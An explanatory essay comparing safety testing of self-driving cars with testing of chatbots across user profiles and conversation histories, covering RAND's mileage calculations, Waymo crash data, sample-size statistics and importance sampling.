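# What self-driving car testing can teach about testing chatbots across users and conversation histories

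## The shared problem: too many situations to test

People use self-driving cars and chatbots in far more situations than developers can test before release. Car developers faced this problem first and found that they could not solve it by driving test miles. They turned to sampling that concentrates on dangerous traffic, libraries of reusable test situations, and release in stages with crash reporting. Chatbot developers face a similar problem, but their situations differ in who the users are and what they have said before, rather than in roads and traffic.

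### Automated vehicles and their limits

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) requires that the system can perform the whole driving task "on a sustained basis". Cruise control that also steers does not qualify. The driver remains responsible for the car throughout when using such assistance systems, under a legal text published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database. The best-known automated vehicles are the robotaxis of Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet. Its driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

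The stated conditions make up the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and area for which the developer designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A developer can expand a domain, as Waymo did in October 2026 when it added nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

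The domain reduces the testing needed, because a car that never drives in snow doesn't have to be tested in snow. In practice, though, its boundaries are blurry. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum read the public descriptions of ten commercial driving systems, all for private cars rather than robotaxis. General Motors ruled out "rain", while the start-up comma.ai ruled out only "heavy rain", and neither description defined when rain becomes heavy. The researchers then sampled images from two driving datasets collected by comma.ai and checked them against the domain of the company's own steering system. In one dataset, 46.4% of the sampled images fell outside that domain, and in the other, 42.4% did.

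In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Both requirements cover every situation the car will meet inside its domain. A test run before release gives direct evidence only about the situations in that run, so testers always need an argument for extending the results to the rest.

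### How a chatbot receives information about its user

A chatbot combines a language model, which is a program that continues text, with a product that assembles the text for it. Before each reply, the product typically puts together the developer's instructions, any custom instructions from the user's settings ("I'm a nurse, keep it short"), notes from earlier sessions, the conversation so far, and the new message. The model generates its answer from all of this text, so two people who type identical words can get different answers, and so can one person on two different days.

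The user profile is the set of facts about a user that affect whether an answer is safe, such as age, health, circumstances and beliefs. The history is everything that has reached the model from earlier turns, earlier sessions and stored memory and can influence the next answer. Keeping the two separate is useful because a fact in the profile can be missing from the history.

Suppose two people ask, "My back is killing me, can I take ibuprofen tonight?" One is a healthy thirty-year-old, and a yes with the usual dose is a good answer. The other takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and adding ibuprofen raises her risk of serious bleeding. She mentioned the warfarin three weeks ago, when she asked which vegetables to avoid. If the product stored that remark, the chatbot can use it to warn her. If not, the chatbot has to ask about other medicines or mention blood thinners unprompted to answer safely.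 A yes that is fine for the first person would be dangerous for the second, so a tester who reads only the question and the answer cannot tell whether the answer is safe.

### Counting users and counting traffic

Twelve traits that might matter to safety, with only four values each (four age bands, four levels of kidney function, and so on), give 4¹², or 16,777,216, different profiles. Combining these with thirty kinds of conversation history gives more than 503 million combinations. Trying the ibuprofen question on all of them would take sixteen years at one test conversation per second. A developer with enough computers to run 10,000 per second would need only fourteen hours, so testing every combination might be feasible for one question asked once. But users ask millions of different questions, the same input can produce different replies, every reply has to be judged, and the tests have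 to be repeated for each new version of the model.

Twelve traits is a modest assumption. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists nineteen protected characteristics alone, among them age, disability, pregnancy and migration status. With four values each, they yield about 275 billion profiles. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated users, drew on 867 traits. Test suites tend to include many conversations but few distinct users. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments covering 64,698 scored conversations, all built from eight personas with names like "budget_conscious" and "error_prone". *Testing the Testers* (2025), a comparison of platforms for testing voice agents, crossed fifteen scenarios with three personas. Neither project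 set out to cover the population of users for safety, so the small numbers are not a flaw, but they give an idea of how far such tests are from that coverage.

The count of 503 million is too high in that many combinations are rare or impossible, such as a retired nine-year-old, and most traits make no difference to most questions. But it is also too low, because thirty kinds of history is a very coarse division. If each user message could be one of just five kinds, a conversation with ten of them could still take 9.8 million different courses.

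Now compare a standard traffic hazard. Waymo (2022) names a car suddenly changing lanes among the dangers for which it built its collision-avoidance tests. Such a test needs a scenario, meaning a described course of events: here, another car cuts in ahead of the automated one. A few continuous numbers capture most of what matters, namely the gap between the cars, the closing speed, and the automated car's own speed. Let the gap be $g$, the closing speed $v$, the delay before braking $\tau$ and the braking rate $a$. If the other car holds its speed, the automated car closes a distance of

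$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before the two speeds match, and it avoids contact when that distance is smaller than $g$. With a delay of one second and braking at 5 m/s², a closing speed of 5 m/s uses up 7.5 metres, and 5.5 m/s uses up about 8.5. Given a gap of 20 metres both are comfortable. Trouble begins at 10 m/s, where the sum comes to exactly 20. (The car's own speed enters if the other driver goes on to brake to a standstill.) Twenty values for each of the three numbers make 8,000 simulations, and a tester can mostly judge the points in between from their neighbours, because a slightly smaller gap leaves slightly less room.

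Users can't be arranged in order like this. A profile of twelve traits, each with four possible values, has 36 neighbours that differ from it in a single trait, and a safe result for the profile doesn't guarantee a safe result for any of them. The woman on warfarin could match the healthy man in eleven of the twelve traits. There is also no halfway state between taking warfarin and not taking it, where a tester could see the answers getting gradually worse and know that a boundary is close.

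The difference is one of degree, because real driving is less smooth than the formula. Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a self-driving car can handle the same stretch of road differently at different times of day, perhaps because the sun's angle changes. Even though the cars move smoothly, the software that has to notice the other car may respond abruptly to small changes. Cummings saw the same instability in language models, whose replies change when a user reorders the words of a prompt. Chatbot testers have to deal with this instability and also with outcomes that depend on one fact about the user.

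### Three questions a tester may ask

Any statement about how safe a system is needs a unit of exposure, such as a mile, a conversation or a user-month, in which testers count opportunities for failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half the miles it now drives carry no passenger. Crashes per ride and crashes per mile would give different pictures of that fleet's safety, and a crash on an empty mile can hurt a pedestrian but not a Waymo passenger. With chatbots, a rate per conversation can miss a harm that builds up over months of daily use.

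The rate also depends on who turns up. The base distribution gives how often each situation occurs in real use. Write $p(x)$ for the share of exposure that falls in situation $x$, and $f(x)$ for the probability of failure there. The overall failure rate is then

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are with people on blood thinners, and it gives a harmful answer in one in 500 of those conversations and in none of the others. Then $R$ is 0.01 × 0.002, or 20 failures per million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no failures about four times in five, even though people on blood thinners face a hundred times the average risk.

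To measure how often the system fails, $R$, a tester needs both the base distribution and the failure probabilities. This takes a lot of testing when harms are rare, and Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* points to a 2016 paper from the research organisation RAND on how many miles it would take. Checking whether a given situation causes failure takes much less testing, because the tester can stage that situation, repeatedly if the system's behaviour varies, without knowing the base distribution. But an engineer who finds forty harmful answers this way still doesn't know the failure rate. Neither kind of test shows whether the tests cover what matters, since a situation that nobody thought of doesn't appear in the results.

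Driving research has methods for each of these. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes statistical methods that reproduce ordinary traffic patterns, searches for extreme situations likely to expose defects, and criteria for covering road layouts and moving objects. It concludes that the field remains fragmented, with no unified approach to validation.

### Who has made the comparison before

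Khlaaf (2023) made an early proposal to apply automotive assurance to general AI. She wanted to extend the operational design domain to such systems because, she argued, evaluating them without one is "intractable". McDermid, Jia and Habli make a similar complaint in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Traditional safety engineers judge a product in its context of use, while developers of frontier AI mostly assess the model's capabilities apart from any use. Context matters because the same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home and a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy in a factory. Car engineers have tried to assess single components apart from a specific car, and McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is hard. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, so the analyst has to work through every possible arrangement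 instead of the one in the actual car. A general chatbot seems to present an extreme version of the same problem.

In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the broadest argument for learning from other industries. They want measures that track real-world risk, improve with experience, and have institutions to support them. Much of the history they cite is about cars. The car industry first blamed drivers for crashes. Regulators and engineers then turned to how well the car itself protects people, and in Europe that concern later extended to pedestrians and cyclists. The paper's most telling example for chatbots, though, is a medical harm that was concentrated in one kind of user and came to light only in use. Reports collected after the release of COVID-19 vaccines helped reveal heart inflammation, which led to a warning and adjusted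 dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledge what is new about generative AI. Developers deliberately leave its purpose open, the same input can lead to different outputs, and people may carry on a relationship with a chatbot over a long time. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered the interaction between human and machine. The researchers argue for principles and leave open whether any particular method from driving tests would work on users.

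Brooke Hopkins, who led work on evaluation infrastructure at Waymo, founded Coval, a company that simulates conversations to test voice and chat agents. Maginative's *AI Testing Platform Coval Raises $3.3M to Scale Agent Evaluation Tech* quotes her as saying that Waymo's problems "were exactly what the rest of the AI industry was facing". She has a commercial interest in the comparison, but she has also worked on testing in both industries.

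Others draw different warnings from self-driving cars. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) cites more than 278,000 American traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024 and blames Congress for failing to speed up automated vehicles. That figure covers all motor-vehicle deaths, and the piece concedes that the failed bills would not have prevented every one. Still, delay does harm, and anyone who demands endless testing ignores that.

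Cummings drew the opposite lesson in 2023. Her article mixes driver assistance with driverless cars, and its account of what language models cannot do is out of date, but one of her cases is still relevant. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with laser, radar and camera sensors. The laser sensor had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected that reading and estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Cummings used the crash to argue that developers must keep updating their models as the surroundings change. She also asked regulators to define "reasonable operating boundaries" for AI and to issue permits based on them.

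## How many miles, and how many conversations, would prove safety

The most direct way to measure the safety of an automated vehicle is to drive it in ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, calculated how far it would have to drive. Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, then had 55 cars. Between 2009 and 2015 it drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. That was too little driving to draw any conclusion about how the cars compared with human drivers on injuries or deaths.

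Human drivers rarely crash relative to the distance they cover. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover the average distance per death.

### Miles without a failure

Kalra and Paddock began with the most favourable case, a car that never fails during the test. Let $F$ be the probability of a failure in any one mile and $R = 1 - F$ the probability of getting through that mile without one. If the miles are independent, the probability of $n$ clean miles in a row is $R^n$. A tester who wants to rule out failure rates above some limit has to consider how easily a car exactly at the limit would pass by luck. For a confidence level $C$, that probability may be at most $1 - C$. Setting $R^n = 1 - C$ and solving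 for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

With 95% confidence and a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $n$ is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Because $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3, the distance a car must drive without a failure to reach 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The distance needed is 275 million miles at 95% confidence, 422 million at 99%, and 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. One death during the test raises the distance needed at 95% confidence to 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million, because a car that is slightly too dangerous is more likely to have one or two deaths by luck than none.

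### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, the tester has to count failures. If the test distance produces $x$ failures on average, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{x}$, so a 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{x}$ to either side, or $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a share of the count. Reducing that margin to 20% takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 failures. If a car kills people as often as human drivers do, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100.

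Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes a gap that is large compared with this noise. Let $H$ be the human rate and $A$ the improvement, so that the car's true rate is $(1-A)H$. Over $n$ miles the car has on average $AHn$ fewer deaths than human drivers would. At 95% confidence this gap has to reach 1.645 standard deviations of the car's own count, which gives

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2}\cdot\frac{1.645^2}{H}.$$

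For a 20% improvement, $n$ is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the car. The standard deviation of the car's count is 6.6, so the gap of 10.8 is about 1.645 standard deviations, just wide enough to show that the car is better. But the actual count will be above its average about half the time, and the tester will then fail to recognise the improvement. The test's power, which is the chance of recognising a true improvement, is therefore only 50%. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles.

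| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than humans, 50% power | 5 billion (225 years) | 70 million (3.2 years) | 28 million (1.3 years) |
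| 20% better than humans, 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The years are for the imaginary fleet of 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock give all the entries except those for injuries and crashes at 50% power, which follow from their formula.

Testers can measure crash rates in a few years, but they can't measure death rates before release. The figures in all three columns are on the low side because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

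### What has to stay constant

These formulas require a constant failure rate and independent miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that such a model may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. A car in development doesn't fit that description, because engineers keep revising its software and the company keeps adding streets and cities where it drives. A million failure-free miles in dry suburbs are weak evidence that the car is safe in a city centre at night.

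Independence fails when one cause affects many cars at once. At the beginning of April 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down in Wuhan. Cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). When a fleet stops all at once, that is closer to one failure than to hundreds, and the trouble-free miles its cars drove earlier were not hundreds of separate tests of whatever they all depended on.

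### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced these numbers long before self-driving cars. Civil aviation commonly requires critical equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. At NASA, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If each input to the software has the same small probability of causing a failure, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

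Developers repair the faults they find during a test, so the program may now be more reliable than its past record suggests. Butler and Finelli checked how much this helps. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating that trend, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

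Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose she starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the software then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

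$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half. A failure-free run therefore gives even odds of another of the same length, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini added that the tests must statistically resemble real use, and that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes.

The Bayesian version can also include evidence other than driving. In the simplest case, prior evidence counts as $b$ extra clean hours, and $t_0$ in the formula becomes $b + t_0$. If design reviews and simulations counted as 200 million clean miles, a car would need only 75 million more miles of driving to reach RAND's 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 paper on automated vehicles, develops a cautious method of this kind and compares it with RAND's calculation. The 200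 million is hard to justify, though. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who needs a median of a million hours to failure and can test for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

### What ten years of driving settled

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crash rate with that of local human drivers, adjusted for where its cars drive. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo gives the difference in serious crashes as 55, which works out to three crashes instead of the roughly 58 expected from the benchmark.

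The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the two rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. Results varied by city, with a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles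 91% less often than human drivers did.

IIHS counted the crashes independently, but it had to take the mileage from Waymo. Companies aren't required to report how far their cars drive, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer it, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates.

These results came far sooner than RAND's table might suggest, for two reasons. One is the size of the improvement. In the formula above, the factor $(1-A)/A^2$ is 380 for an improvement of 5%, 20 for one of 20%, and about 0.3 for one of 80%, which is why Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The formula doesn't work at 80%, because it gives a distance too short to expect even one death. An exact calculation gives about 578 million miles, a twentieth of the 11 billion needed for a 20% improvement.

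The other reason is that serious-injury crashes are more common than deaths. Waymo's benchmark for them is 0.21 per million miles, about twenty times RAND's death rate. So *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) could already report a statistically significant reduction in these crashes at 56.7 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 12 of them over that distance at the current benchmark rate.

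Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than the national one. At RAND's national rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo's record includes at least two fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a website for lawyers and crash victims, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Understanding AI reports that the other happened that September, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle. If Waymo's cars had the national death rate, there would be a 43% chance, approximately, of two or fewer deaths over this distance. Two deaths are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate.

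The national rate is only a rough guide. It includes motorcycles and rural highways, whereas Waymo's cars often drive empty, as Hubbard reported. Waymo's published comparisons don't include deaths as a separate category because the company has too few miles to detect a difference. With two deaths, it would need the 578 million miles mentioned above to get under RAND's limit. Waymo's total mileage rose from 220.6 million at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would get under the limit around the end of 2027 if nobody else died.

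This record shows that Kalra and Paddock underestimated how large fleets would become, but it doesn't refute their claim, which was about proving safety before release. Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, nine times as far as their hypothetical 100 cars. At that rate it covers 275 million miles in about sixteen months, though the 11 billion would still take 56 years. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so passengers, pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk while most of the evidence was being collected.

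The total also combines miles from many software versions. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. The record is therefore strong evidence that the service has been much safer than human drivers where it operates, but weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to decide on releases and treats the crash record as a check afterwards.

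Putting cars into service also exposes failures that are hard to foresee. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Two other vehicles collided as one of them tried to get around it, and a pickup truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. This was one of 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed from a period when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

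### The same calculation for conversations

Chatbot tests can count conversations instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that at most one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, a developer would need 3 million conversations without a single failure, by the rule of three. If failures do occur at that rate, the developer would need 96 million conversations to measure the rate to within 20%, and 124 million to show with 80% power that a new version's failure rate is 20% lower than a known rate of one in a million.

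Existing test suites are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight suites of harmful requests, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Even if a model never fails on those 2,100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 701. To show a rate below one in 1,000, a tester needs more than 2,995 prompts without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 times would have no failures on StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, 73% of the time. For a limit of one in 100, 299 prompts without a failure are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. But these prompts were written to provoke harm, so even a precise failure rate on them can't be converted into a rate per ordinary conversation.

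Trying each prompt once is not enough either, because replies vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that sampling repeatedly produced at least one harmful output for significantly more queries than sampling once. A woman on warfarin who gets a safe answer to her ibuprofen question today may get a dangerous one when she asks again. Each of the 3 million conversations therefore needs a newly sampled user and a newly sampled reply.

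Whether one failure in a million is good enough depends on how many people use the product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100 serious failures every day. Reducing that to one a day would require a limit of one in 100 million, and supporting that limit would take 300 million conversations without a serious failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) starts from the premise that users call a released model more often than testers did, and with more varied inputs, so behaviour too rare to appear in tests can still appear after release.

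A chatbot can also meet an overall limit on its failure rate while failing much more often in a small group of users. Suppose a developer divides users into 1,000 equal strata, meaning groups that it samples and reports separately, such as people over 75 with kidney disease. Of 3 million conversations, 3,000 would come from each stratum, and 3,000 clean conversations only support a limit of one failure in 1,000. The chatbot could fail that often in one stratum, never fail in the other 999, and still have an overall rate of one in a million. Supporting a limit of one in a million for every stratum would take 3 million clean conversations from each, or 3 billion in total.

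Even then, each of the 1,000 strata has a 5% chance of passing if its true failure rate is just over the limit. Keeping the risk of any such mistake to 5% across all the strata takes about 9.9 million conversations in each, or 9.9 billion in total. The developer could use fewer by assuming that similar groups have similar failure rates, but that is risky where a single fact, such as a prescription for warfarin, separates safe answers from dangerous ones.

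### When the same users come back

The rule of three assumes that conversations are independent trials, but conversations with the same user are not, because the same health, beliefs and stored memories keep coming up. If the chatbot handled one user's last 49 conversations safely, the tester learns little more about other people from the fiftieth.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Suppose each user contributes $m$ conversations, and let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same user. If one outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ of them has variance

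$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 50 conversations per user and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. So 3 million conversations with 60,000 users provide about as much information as 508,000 independent ones. To match 3 million independent conversations, the tester would need 17.7 million at 50 per user. Each additional conversation with the same user adds less information, and however large $m$ becomes, a user never provides more than $1/r$ independent conversations would, which is ten in this case.

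This especially weakens the evidence from tests with few simulated users (language models that play a person in a test conversation). The persona experiments mentioned earlier produced 64,698 scored conversations from eight personas. If the correlation between conversations with the same persona were 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence about a whole population as 80 independent conversations.

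The design effect is an approximation, and it can mislead when failures are rare. If one user in 100,000 has a profile for which one conversation in ten goes badly wrong, and everybody else is safe, the overall failure rate is one in a million and the correlation between conversations with the same user is 0.1. A test of 60,000 users with 50 conversations each would then find no failures 55% of the time, compared with 5% if the same number of conversations were independent. The design effect predicts 60%, so it is close in this case.

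Now suppose that four-fifths of the risk is spread evenly over all users and the rest comes from the one user in 2.5 million whose conversations go wrong half the time. The overall rate and the correlation are the same as before, but the test comes out clean only 9% of the time. How often a bad system passes therefore depends on how the risk is distributed among users as well as on the correlation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

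### Cheap conversations

Chatbots cost much less to test than cars. Suppose a test mile costs one dollar and a simulated conversation costs one cent, including the simulated user and a second model that judges the result. RAND's 275 million miles would then cost $275 million, and its 11 billion miles would cost $11 billion. Three million conversations would cost $30,000, and the 3 billion for 1,000 strata would cost $30 million. A tester running 1,000 one-minute conversations at a time would finish the 3 million in 50 hours. A service with 100 million real conversations a day handles 3 million in about 43 minutes.

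Butler and Finelli anticipated this case. They found testing a flight-control system hopeless because it handles ten inputs a second, and each one could cause a failure. If a system received only one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, checking the same requirement would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A chatbot that talks with a given user once or twice a day is much closer to this slow system. But they also warned that someone has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per conversation, human raters would need 50,000 hours to check 3 million conversations, or about 28 working years for one person.

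In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after almost two decades and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the doubt is then about the equipment that runs the tests and the test oracle, which decides whether a test ended in failure. If a judge model misses half of all harmful answers, 3 million conversations that it passes as clean support an upper limit of two failures per million instead of one.

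Testing with simulated users adds further doubt. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The simulated distance was close to RAND's 11 billion miles, but it could not establish the death rate on real roads, because the simulator's designers decide how often dangerous situations occur in it. Likewise, 3 million failure-free conversations with simulated users put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of profiles and histories the tester chose. If nobody in that mix takes warfarin, the chatbot can pass the test and still give the wrong answer about ibuprofen to everyone who does.

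## Importance sampling: making rare dangerous traffic common

Simulated miles cost little, but crashes are as rare in a realistic simulator as on a real road, and filling the simulator with reckless drivers would distort the measured crash rate. In importance sampling, the tester corrects for this by making dangerous situations more common by a known factor and then dividing the weight of each resulting failure by the same factor. Engineers applied the technique to automated vehicles in the mid-2010s, when statisticians were already using it for rare events in finance, insurance and telecommunication networks.

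### How the weighting works

The tester starts with the base distribution $p(x)$, which engineers fit to recordings of human driving. The tester then chooses a test distribution $q(x)$ that gives dangerous situations a larger share, draws $n$ situations from it, and runs the car through each one. Let $y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of a situation is $p(x)/q(x)$, so a situation that the test makes 100 times more common than it really is has a weight of 1/100. The estimated failure rate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

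$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true rate $R$. A run lands on situation $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and then fails with probability $f(x)$, so its expected weighted outcome is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = R.$$

The $q(x)$ cancels only where it isn't zero. If a situation occurs in real traffic and can lead to a failure, $q$ must give it nonzero probability. Otherwise its failures drop out of the sum and the estimate is too low.

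How far a single estimate may stray from $R$ depends on the variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}-R^2\right].$$

A good $q$ gives a much smaller variance than ordinary sampling. But if $q$ is tiny where failures are fairly likely, the fraction there becomes huge, and the variance can be larger than with ordinary sampling.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is tight, and the car crashes in a tenth of the tight ones and never in the others. The true rate is then one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. Measuring it to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 crashes, which means 9.6 million cut-ins from ordinary traffic. If the tester instead makes half of the test runs tight, each tight run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 runs the tester would see about 1,000 tight cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash rate would be 100 × 0.0002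 / 2,000, which is again one in 100,000. By the variance formula, about 1,800 runs are enough for the same 20% margin, less than a five-thousandth of the number needed from ordinary traffic.

The ideal $q$ would contain only failures, in the same proportions as on the road. If the situation fully determines the outcome, every run would then fail with the same weight, $R$, so one run would give $R$ exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing $R$, but practical methods are designed to approximate it.

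### Cut-ins recorded in Michigan

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, applied the method to one hazard, a slower car changing lanes in front of the car being tested. They took their base distribution from a programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 2,842 vehicles recorded 34.9 million miles of everyday driving. Sensors on 98 of the cars detected 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles, and in 173,692 of these the gap between the two vehicles was closing.

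The researchers modeled each cut-in with three variables: the speed of the car that cuts in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They drew speeds directly from the recorded values and fitted curves to the reciprocals of the other two (one over the gap, one over the time to collision), so that the dangerous cases would lie in the long, thin tail of each curve. At a given speed, the gap had little effect on the time to collision, so they treated the two as independent.

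To choose $q$, they used the cross-entropy method, a search that proceeds in rounds. It considers only distributions of a simple form, here exponential curves with an adjustable mean, and looks for the one closest to the ideal $q$. In each round the program simulates a batch of cut-ins from the current $q$, picks out those that ended in the event of interest, and moves the mean to their weighted average. If $z_j$ is the reciprocal of the gap in run $j$ and $w_j$ is the run's weight, the new mean is

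$$\frac{\sum_j w_j\,y_j\,z_j}{\sum_j w_j\,y_j}.$$

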